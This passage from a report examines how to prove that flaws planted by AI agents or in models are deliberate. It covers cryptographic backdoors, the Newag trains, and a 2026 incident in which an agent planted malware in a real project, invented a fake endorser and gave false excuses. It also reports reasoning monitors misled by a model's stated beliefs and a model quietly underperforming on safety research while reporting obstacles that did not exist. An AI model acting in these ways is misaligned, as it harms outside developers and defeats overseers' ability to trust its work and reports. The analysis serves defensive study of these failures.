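A captured input could also help, because subtracting the original input from the altered one gives k, and anyone who knows k can change any decision. The judge could test k on the unmodified model and compare it with a random list of the same kind. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using models they had built themselves in ordinary Python. After they tuned the construction, the real key changed 99.8% of decisions and a random key changed 49%, about what chance would give.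 Their six statistical tests found no difference between the tampered and honest models. The models were small, with at most 128 input numbers, and the researchers don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They also point out that someone who keeps a log of inputs might notice the same change recurring in unrelated submissions.

An accuser without the secret key k could still put its own key into a new model, as Checkoway and colleagues did with Dual EC. That would prove that whoever supplies the random numbers can plant a backdoor, but the demonstration would give the same result even if the firm were honest.

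### Extending the result to larger models

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the 2022 construction because people without the key can make altered inputs at least as effective as the planter's. Their own construction gives the planter a large advantage over people without the key, provable under standard cryptographic assumptions. It also has a different effect, letting the planter make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. In a face-recognition system, for example, this might let one person pass for another.

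Their backdoor works in networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish tampered from untampered models only slightly better than by guessing, and its advantage shrinks as the compression increases.

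The reason is much the same as in Dual EC. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs that produce almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The planter knows one such pair from the start because they built the first layer around it, so the presence of a backdoor amounts to little more than somebody knowing the key.

Results are weaker for the image models that people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in three kinds of image classifier. On one standard set of pictures, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. They also give a proof of undetectability, but Eggen and colleagues object that it compares the tampered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. People don't normally publish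 models like that, so the proof doesn't show that a tampered model looks like an ordinary one. Eggen and colleagues have their own construction for modern image models, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Eggen and colleagues describe two earlier methods for planting backdoors in language models. The first hides the backdoor with an encryption technique that is still far too slow for practical use. The second plants a backdoor that nobody can trigger without the key, but someone who reads the weights may be able to detect it.

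Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a planter who can only attach false labels to training examples can't create a key-locked backdoor. The training process has to learn the secret rule from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. Making the rule too hard for the defender to learn would also stop the model from learning it. Consistent with the proof, no backdoor in experiments on four language models both worked for the planter and stayed hidden from the defender.

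The proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, which may be hard to get before any harm has occurred. It also doesn't apply if the planter can edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. An AI agent that runs a company's training jobs may be able to do both.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

As Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest, a company can prevent the random-number attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a mathematical proof that the firm used them as instructed. However, producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. This defense also doesn't suit a company that hires the firm for its expertise and so can't specify the training procedure in advance.

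Further training may not remove the backdoor. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard method of further training, leaves it unchanged. The paper's defence is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This can neutralise a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input, but someone who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

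Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare a better approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for three results:

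1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of those two answers, which should be x + y because u cancels out

For example, to add 3 and 4 modulo 10 with u = 6, the program computes 3 + 6 = 9, then 4 − 6 = 8, then 9 + 8 = 7. Each of the three requests has at most about a 15% chance of returning a wrong answer, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. A planter who has corrupted the answer to 3 + 4 gains little, because the user rarely requests that sum directly.

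The researchers extend the idea to machine-learning models. They prove that it works whatever the planter has done to the model, as long as the model remains accurate on average and the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. Loan decisions might come close to such a pattern, but nobody has shown that writing software does.

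A defender could also try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. The trigger is chosen at random to give the defender a chance. The defender can win efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The researchers also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for programs in general.

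## Whether the flaw was planted on purpose

Suppose a judge sends a request to the upload service's storage bucket from an outside computer and gets back a customer's contract. The coding agent may have opened the bucket because it misread the documentation, or it may have done so deliberately, to give outsiders access. The access rule is identical in both cases, so retrieving the contract doesn't show whether the agent planted the flaw on purpose.

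Sometimes the evidence of intent is a feature of the flaw that no honest task would need, such as an explicit trigger. Otherwise the judge has to look at how the author introduced the change, what the author did when someone objected and, if the author is an AI, what it does when researchers put it in the same position again.

### Flaws that pass for mistakes

*Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) compares weaknesses in encryption from a saboteur's point of view. The saboteur adds a weakness, and an attacker, who may be someone else, uses it later. Schneier and colleagues call anyone who added a weakness a saboteur, even if they did so by accident, so that weaknesses can be compared without first settling anyone's motives.

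One measure is plausible deniability, or how easily someone who finds a weakness could take it for an honest mistake. This is separate from how hard the weakness is to find. Anyone who reads the storage bucket's access rule can see that it lets strangers in, but the agent could easily pass it off as carelessness. The maintenance route is also easy to find, but its date check is much harder to explain as a mistake.

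Schneier and colleagues take their example of an apparent accident from Debian, a version of Linux. A maintainer of Debian's copy of OpenSSL removed some lines because debugging tools had flagged them as probable bugs. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for encryption keys. From September 2006 to May 2008, only 15 bits of randomness remained, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Schneier and colleagues note that a saboteur who had planned this could have given the same explanation, because an engineer without cryptographic training might have made the change in good faith.

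They also rate weaknesses by control, or how far the saboteur can limit who uses them. Anyone could exploit the Debian weakness. A saboteur who wants exclusive access can make the flaw check for their signature, as the xz backdoor did, but honest bugs don't normally do this, so the check makes the flaw harder to pass off as an accident. Dual EC's constants are a worrying exception, since they could give one party exclusive access without any visible check.

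The way a flaw got into the code can also show that it was planted. In 2003 someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and altered one function so that any program calling it in a special way would gain full control of the machine. The new line had one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so it made the caller the administrator instead of checking whether the caller already was. Programmers often make this mistake, and a reviewer who saw only the line could have thought it was an accident, but the break-in showed that it was deliberate.

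### The Newag trains

In 2022 several trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag failed to start after an independent workshop serviced them. The workshop hired members of Dragon Sector, a team of security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did. They published their findings in December 2023.

According to the researchers, some trains compared their own position with the coordinates of repair workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and locked themselves after standing at one of them for about ten days. An undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab released the lock. Another train reported a compressor fault, although its compressor worked, whenever

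day ≥ 21 and month ≥ 11 and year ≥ 2021

The author probably meant the condition to hold from 21 November 2021 onwards. As written, it holds only in the last days of November and December each year, so the hidden code itself seems to contain an honest mistake.

Newag denied putting any such locks in its software and suggested that someone else had tampered with the trains. It later sued the researchers and the workshop.

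The researchers had strong evidence that someone acted on purpose, because a train can run without any information about where its manufacturer's competitors are. Newag mainly disputed who was responsible, which can't be determined from the code alone. The researchers found similar locks in trains belonging to several operators, which makes tampering by a single workshop unlikely, but this is an argument about opportunity and motive that a judge can't check by running the code. A company that accuses a coding agent can usually show responsibility more easily, provided that its records show which agent made each change and people can't make changes under the agent's name.

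### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a student accused an AI agent of planting malicious code, without knowing that it was an AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

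In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent failed to get in by the intended methods and wrongly concluded that a real developer, who maintained the open-source network scanner myNetwork, was part of the exercise. Under a false name, the agent proposed an update containing a hidden dropper, which is code that installs malicious software on the computer that runs it.

Reuters identified the student as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old at the University of Texas at Dallas. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for open-source projects to contribute to so that he would have work to show employers. He found the update and posted a public warning that it contained malware. The agent replied that the update was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree that the update was clean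 and to press the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone.

Accounts differ on how Demir confirmed the charge. According to AISI, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Reuters doesn't mention this and reports that Demir turned to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. SC Media reports that he did both, running the code in his own sandbox and using Claude to help evaluate it. SC Media's account is probably right, since it fits both of the others.

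The difference matters because a sandbox run is a demonstration the maintainer could have repeated without trusting Demir. Claude's opinion only added another voice to an argument in which the agent already had two. Claude was also made by the same company as the agent, though Demir couldn't have known that.

The maintainer rejected the update "for security reasons", and AISI found no evidence that the agent had caused any real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed the agent only because of unusual network traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

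### What gave the agent away

Running the code in a sandbox would have proved that it installed malware, but not that anyone had included the malware deliberately. SC Media reports that after Demir's warning, the agent altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. Leftover test code would have behaved the same way in the sandbox.

The agent's other actions make that excuse very hard to believe. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. That alone is only moderately suspicious, because an embarrassed programmer might also clean up quickly. But the agent also invented a colleague to vouch for the code, which embarrassment doesn't explain. The agent's recorded reasoning, the text that a model writes as it works through a task, is even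 stronger evidence. According to AISI's summary of it, the agent timed its fake endorsements to look like independent feedback.

This evidence shows that the agent planted the code on purpose, but not whether it was knowingly attacking a real person. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) ("An Anthropic model continued a cyberattack against a real person") reports that the agent, in its reasoning, described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but other users in the same conversation as real people. Anthropic found no sign that the agent had aims beyond solving the exercise. The exercise may also have pushed it towards extreme measures, because AISI had given some agents faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

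Recorded reasoning is useful evidence that human saboteurs rarely leave, but a judge should be careful with it. Anthropic learned this from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic at first reported that the model believed this. In September 2026 Anthropic withdrew the claim, saying it shouldn't have inferred the model's actual beliefs from its stated ones. It also tested monitors that look for sabotage by reading a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. A watchdog AI that relies on such text could drop a correct accusation for the same reason.

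Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for signs that Mythos 5's stated reasons were excuses. They asked the model whether the myNetwork maintainer was a real person. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, even though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and all of them favoured the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead.

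Järviniemi and colleagues also repeated the question after every step of a simulated attack. The further the attack went, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. Yet another model reviewed the information Mythos 5 was receiving and judged that in 18 of 25 runs it pointed towards a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It makes "I thought it was a simulation" a weak defence, but it also makes it hard to say what the model knew.

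### Running the accused model again

Researchers can do something with an AI that nobody can do with a human suspect. In a replay, they return the accused model to a point just before the act and let it choose again, many times. For the upload service, a replay would go like this:

1. The company restores the same model with the same instructions, the same files and the record of its work up to the moment before it changed the bucket's access rule.
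2. A simulator stands in for the real service, so nothing the model does has any effect outside the test.
3. The model continues from that point 100 times, and the company counts how often it opens the bucket.
4. The company changes one fact and repeats the test. For example, it adds a note saying that the bucket holds customers' private contracts.

The last step is the most useful for judging intent. If the agent opened the bucket because it thought it held product photos, the note should stop it from doing so again. If it still opens the bucket in most runs, misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

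In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each published replays of the July incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Infobae identifies these as Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. It also gives the results of changing what Mythos 5 had in front of it:

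| Point in the attack | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before it started | Nothing | Started in 83% of replays |
| Before it started | A warning that real people could be harmed | Started in 13% |
| Already under way | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Already under way | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

AISI's replays belong with the lower half of the table, although their results seem to contradict the second row, because they began when the model had already posted one trap for the maintainer and was about to submit the malicious update. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, including that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that had every clarification. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT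 ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25. Anthropic's explanation is that the model became convinced its plan was sound because of its own progress notes.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly at the same point, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It could evidently draw the right conclusion from its notes, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answer and action in some replays, though for three of them the gap almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

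### What a replay rate says about one past act

The 83% makes it unlikely that the July attack was a freak result. Models' outputs are partly random, so any model will occasionally behave unusually. If Mythos 5 had attacked in only 1 in 100 replays, the company that made it could reasonably have called the July attack a rare accident, though the company would still have had to explain why the model was capable of such an attack.

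Replays can also make good behaviour look less impressive. In one of the earlier incidents, an internal Anthropic model broke into real systems, realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the runs, so the company concluded that the original restraint may have been luck.

A high replay rate shows that an act came from the model and its situation, but it isn't the probability that the act was deliberate. A coding agent that always misreads the same page of documentation will open the bucket in every replay by honest mistake. The judge learns about intent only by comparing replays in which something relevant has changed.

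The rate also depends heavily on where the replay begins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, included an unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations. An accuser who starts the replays late, when the model has already recommended the attack in its notes, will get a much higher rate than one who starts at the beginning, so a judge should ask for both rates.

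AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The lower rates for the other three models suggest that the situation alone didn't force the attack. They don't show that those models are better behaved in general, because the models may have noticed the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that its good behaviour might be under test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

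GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of their main analysis of the July replays. If an accused model can recognise a replay, its behaviour there is poor evidence of what it did when the consequences were real.

### Flaws that become commoner with certain topics

Researchers can also change a fact that should make no difference. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs and added details to some requests, including subjects the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the programs requested without such details and in 27.2% of those requested for an industrial control system in Tibet.

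A control system's location gives an honest programmer no reason to write less secure code, so the result looks like sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this. It suggested instead that Chinese rules on AI output had led the company to train the model to treat certain subjects negatively, and that this training had unintentionally affected the code it wrote. The difference could also be explained by training data in which the code associated with some regions was of poorer quality.

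Even if the cause were sabotage, the figures would be weak evidence that any one program was sabotaged. Out of 1,000 programs for Tibet, 272 would be vulnerable, but about 190 would have been vulnerable without the mention of Tibet. If mentioning Tibet adds flaws but never removes them, it accounts for 82 of the 272, or 30%. Exploiting the programs wouldn't identify those 82, because an exploit works equally well on all 272.

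A company could run this test on its own coding agent by giving it the same task for different customers. The company should choose the customers before looking at the results, because someone who tries hundreds of names will find a few that seem to produce worse code by chance.

### Putting numbers on intent

Most flaws are mistakes, so a judge needs strong evidence before concluding that a particular one is sabotage. Suppose that for every flaw an agent plants on purpose, agents make 200 comparable flaws by accident. The prior odds of sabotage are then 1 to 200. Suppose also that the agent's recorded reasoning discusses how to keep the bucket's new access rule out of the reviewers' sight, and that such reasoning is 30 times likelier if the agent planted the flaw. The judge multiplies the two:

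odds of sabotage = (1/200) × 30 = 0.15

probability of sabotage = 0.15 / (1 + 0.15) ≈ 13%

The result seems low for such damning evidence, but it may be easier to accept in whole numbers. Suppose there are 100 planted flaws and 20,000 accidental ones. If the incriminating reasoning accompanies 30% of the planted flaws and 1% of the accidental ones, it appears in 30 cases of sabotage and 200 accidents, such as when an agent was only trying to keep a review short. Sabotage accounts for 30 of those 230 cases, or 13%.

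A working exploit doesn't change the odds that the flaw was planted. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because an exploit is equally likely to work on a planted flaw and an accidental one. A denial alone has a ratio close to 1, since innocent and guilty authors both deny the charge.

A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 30 would raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, but only if it were independent of the first. Recorded reasoning and answers to later questions both come from the accused model and may be distorted in the same way, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the odds that the flaw was deliberate. To reach 90%, the judge needs a combined ratio of 1,800.

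The July agent's second identity might be enough by itself to show that the flaw was planted on purpose. If half of all saboteurs invented a supporter when challenged, and only 1 in 10,000 honest authors did, the likelihood ratio would be 5,000 and the probability of sabotage 96%. These numbers are guesses, but the rate among honest authors is surely very small.

The prior is the hardest part to estimate. AISI's 60% for Mythos 5 came from difficult hacking exercises with the safeguards off, so a judge shouldn't use it for an agent that is tidying up an upload service. A judge also shouldn't use odds of 1 to 200 for every flaw. People often make access rules too loose by accident, but they almost never accidentally write code that runs a stranger's commands after a certain date. The prior odds that the flaw was planted are therefore much higher for the maintenance route than for the bucket.

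### Removing the code without settling the question

Many software maintainers would say they don't need to decide whether a flaw was planted on purpose before they act. A route that lets strangers run commands is dangerous regardless of who wrote it or why. The myNetwork maintainer rejected the update on security grounds and didn't have to establish whether the malicious part was left over from testing. If maintainers had to prove intent first, the flaws that are hardest to prove deliberate would stay in place longest.

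This is convincing for the code but less convincing as a complete response, because an agent that loses only the flawed change can keep trying. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws and simply remove them. If the agent plants ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A company can partly deal with this by counting flaws instead of judging each one. If comparable agents introduce a dangerous flaw in 1% of their changes, an agent with that rate has only about a 0.3% chance of introducing 5 or more in 100 changes. The company could stop using an agent that did so without deciding whether it was malicious or incompetent, but counting works poorly against an agent that plants one flaw and waits.

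Suspecting intent also gives people a reason to look for other problems. SC Media reports that while Demir was investigating the myNetwork update, he found that the same account had left a trap in another of the developer's projects, with hidden instructions aimed at the developer's AI coding assistant. Rejecting the update would not have removed that trap.

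## Misleading research conclusions, where nothing can be run

An AI system that analyses data can cause delayed harm without writing any faulty code. Suppose the company with the upload service asks an AI analyst whether a new coding agent introduces fewer security flaws than its current one. The analyst studies a year of trial records and reports that it does, so the company gives the new agent all its programming work. A watchdog AI then accuses the analyst of misleading the company, because the records give no good reason to prefer either agent.

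A judge could test the maintenance route by sending a request and looking for a random string in a file. A research report allows no similar test, and there is no success check that both the accuser and the analyst would accept. It may take years to learn the truth about the two agents, and until then the report does harm by influencing what readers believe and decide.

Misleading conclusions can do more harm when AI systems do research on AI safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AI systems involved is trying to sabotage the research.

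### One question, 256 analyses

Before comparing the agents, the analyst has to settle how to count. Here are eight choices, each with two options that a careful person could defend:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws to count | All of them | Only serious ones |
| What to divide by | Number of changes | Lines of code |
| Code written only for testing | Include | Leave out |
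| The new agent's first month | Include | Leave out as a settling-in period |
| One project with unusually many flaws | Include | Leave out |
| Flaws that reviewers caught before release | Count | Ignore |
| Differences in programming language | Adjust for them | Ignore |
| Differences in how hard the tasks were | Adjust for them | Ignore |

Each choice doubles the number of possible analyses, so there are 2⁸ = 256.

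If the two agents are equally good, each analysis still has about a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, because a difference conventionally counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. The expected number of false findings is therefore 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, or about 13. Roughly half of them will favour the new agent, and an analyst who wants to recommend it needs only one of those. The actual number can be far from 13, because the analyses share most of their data and so tend to produce false findings together. One year's records might produce none and another year's might produce 60.

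Suppose the analyst finds six and reports this one: "After we left out the first month and adjusted for programming language, the new agent introduced significantly fewer serious flaws per change." The statement is true, the code behind it has no bug, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same result.

A judge could run all 256 analyses, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If only six significantly favour the new agent, the conclusion is fragile, meaning it depends on choices that could reasonably have gone the other way. It might still be correct, because with few records most of the analyses would also miss a small but real improvement. Fragility also doesn't show that the analyst misled anyone, because an honest analyst who settled all eight choices before looking at the data would still get a falsely favourable result about 2.5% of the time.

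The analyst's log may be better evidence. If it shows that the analyst ran 256 analyses and reported only one, the judge has good reason to think the analyst picked the result. A capable analyst could avoid leaving this trace by looking through the data, guessing which choices would favour the new agent, and running only the analysis that uses them. Logs of AI research are also hard to read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

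### What becomes of the five links

A judge can prove that the maintenance route exists by pointing to its lines of code. Every line of the analyst's report is correct, and the problem is the 255 analyses it leaves out. Leaving something out is a flaw only if the analyst should have included it. No report can include everything, and experts often disagree about what a fair one would contain.

The nearest equivalent of reachability is that a doubtful choice affects the conclusion and the conclusion affects somebody's decision. The judge can test the first part by changing one choice and rerunning the analysis. If the difference between the agents disappears when the first month is put back, leaving it out affected the conclusion. No program can show whether the report affected the decision, because the managers might have bought the new agent anyway.

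An exploit proves that code is vulnerable by obtaining something forbidden, such as a secret file. A misleading report changes readers' minds. The company could measure this effect by giving some managers the original report and others the results of all 256 analyses. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second chose the new agent, that would show the report is persuasive, but a sound report is persuasive too. To count the changed minds as damage, the judge would have to know that the new agent is no better, and whether it is better is the question the analyst was supposed to answer.

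Future harm is hard to prove even for code, but a tester can set a server's clock to 2028 and run the code. Changing the clock won't show how many flaws the new agent will introduce by then. To find out, the company has to use the agent and wait, and some flaws may stay hidden for years. Even then, the company won't know what the old agent would have done with the same work.

Intent is the hardest thing to prove. When the flaw is in code, the judge may find an explicit trigger that no legitimate task would need. But each of the analyst's eight choices has a legitimate use, and an analyst can make all of them in good faith and still mislead.

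### How far honest analysts differ

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data on football matches and asked them all whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the odds of a red card are the same for both groups, and a ratio of 2 means they are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

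The results varied partly because the 29 teams adjusted for different things, using 21 different combinations in all. For example, defenders may get more red cards than strikers, so a team might want to compare players in the same position. An AI that wanted readers to believe referees were fair could have submitted an analysis like one of the nine, and it would have looked no stranger than an honest team's work.

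A judge may not be able to spot a misleading analysis by its quality. Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether the teams' prior beliefs, their expertise or other analysts' ratings of their work explained the differences, and none of these readily did. A reader who asked an expert to review one analysis would therefore have learned little about where it stood among the 29.

The study is more encouraging about the question itself, because all the significant results were in the same direction. A reader who saw the whole set would learn more than a reader of any one analysis. Seeing the whole set wouldn't protect against a fault in the data, though, because that would affect every team.

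### The parts that a judge can rerun

Some misleading research contains an error that a judge can demonstrate. If the analyst invented a figure, recomputing it from the records will give a different one. If its code counted each of the old agent's flaws twice, the judge can correct the code and see whether the difference between the agents disappears. If it does, the correction is nearly as good as an exploit, because it proves both that the error exists and that the conclusion depends on it. Repeating the trial with new tasks can show that a result was a fluke.

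Rerunning an analysis will not expose a badly chosen question or misleading emphasis. The new agent might introduce fewer flaws in total but more of the kind that let strangers run commands. If the company asked only for the total, an analyst can leave that out without saying anything false. An analyst can also put a favourable result in the summary and the doubts about it on page 14, and every number will still be correct. An AI that expects people to rerun its calculations has a reason to mislead in these ways instead.

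OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. An engineer can check a reported obstacle by retrying the step, but an abandoned solution is harder to catch because the model has made no false statement about it.

OpenAI therefore compared the model's work on matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes the results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the "safety" tasks and about 16% on the "capabilities" tasks. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the model's recorded reasoning contained no obvious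 decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

The comparison shows that the label affected the work, but not why. Marcus Williams, speaking for the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model found the tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse openly. As in CrowdStrike's test of code for Tibet, the averages also don't show which pieces of work the label made worse.

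Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding of a related fault in its next two models, which were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A reader can discover such an omission only by checking the log or running into the same obstacle.

The company could test its own analyst by swapping the two agents' names in the records and running the analysis again. An even-handed analyst should reverse its conclusion. If it instead recommends the agent labeled "new" in 90 of 100 runs, regardless of whose records have that label, it is choosing analyses to suit an answer. It may expect newer products to be better, or assume that the company wants to hear that they are. Either way, the company has good reason not to rely on the report.

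### How well people and models judge research

A judge who can't run anything can only read the work and form an opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how reliable such opinions are for AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

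Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% for revised preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence. To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only those confident preferences where the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that human researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

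The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Fable 5 did better the more it reasoned, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

The models made some basic errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

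The 77% also overstates how well people judge, because it comes from pairs on which a researcher saw a large difference and felt sure. A judge who has to decide whether an analyst should have left out the first month faces a closer call, for which the 53% may be a better guide. On the other hand, nobody in the study had long to think. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The study also tested judgments of research plans, and finding what is missing from a finished report may be easier or harder.

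Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would resolve many of these disagreements. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A judge who reads more carefully will still face the last two kinds of disagreement.

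Greater general ability doesn't seem to help. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores fall over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and end up below chance.

A score below chance is odd, because random guessing would get about half right. With 92 pairs, a score in the low forties could be bad luck. If it isn't, the model consistently picks the proposals that the researchers liked less. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research, and that the "right" answers are only opinions. Newer models could have worse judgement than the ten researchers, or better. TASTE can't show which, because it counts an answer as correct only if it matches what the researchers preferred.

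### Research with a score

AI does much better at research when measurements show what works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks scored every attempt, so nobody had to judge the ideas by how good they sounded.

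In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found improvements for all ten failures. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap the benchmark measured, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents could have found tricks that raised the scores without making the models safer. To check for this, Anthropic tried the best methods on held-out tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked.

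These results are consistent with TASTE. An AI can be excellent at finding what raises a score while people and models are both poor at judging work that has no score. Readers are much less likely to catch a mistaken or dishonest AI researcher when the work is unscored.

One response is to turn as much research as possible into tasks that can be scored. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving such tasks to AI systems, even untrusted ones, because anyone can measure how well the systems did. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

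A higher score does not prove that the work is better. In the Arcadia Impact projects, models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the chosen measures often failed to capture the purpose of the task. For the two coding agents, the obvious measure is how many flaws reviewers find in each agent's work, but an agent that hid its flaws well would score better on it.

### Plans registered in advance

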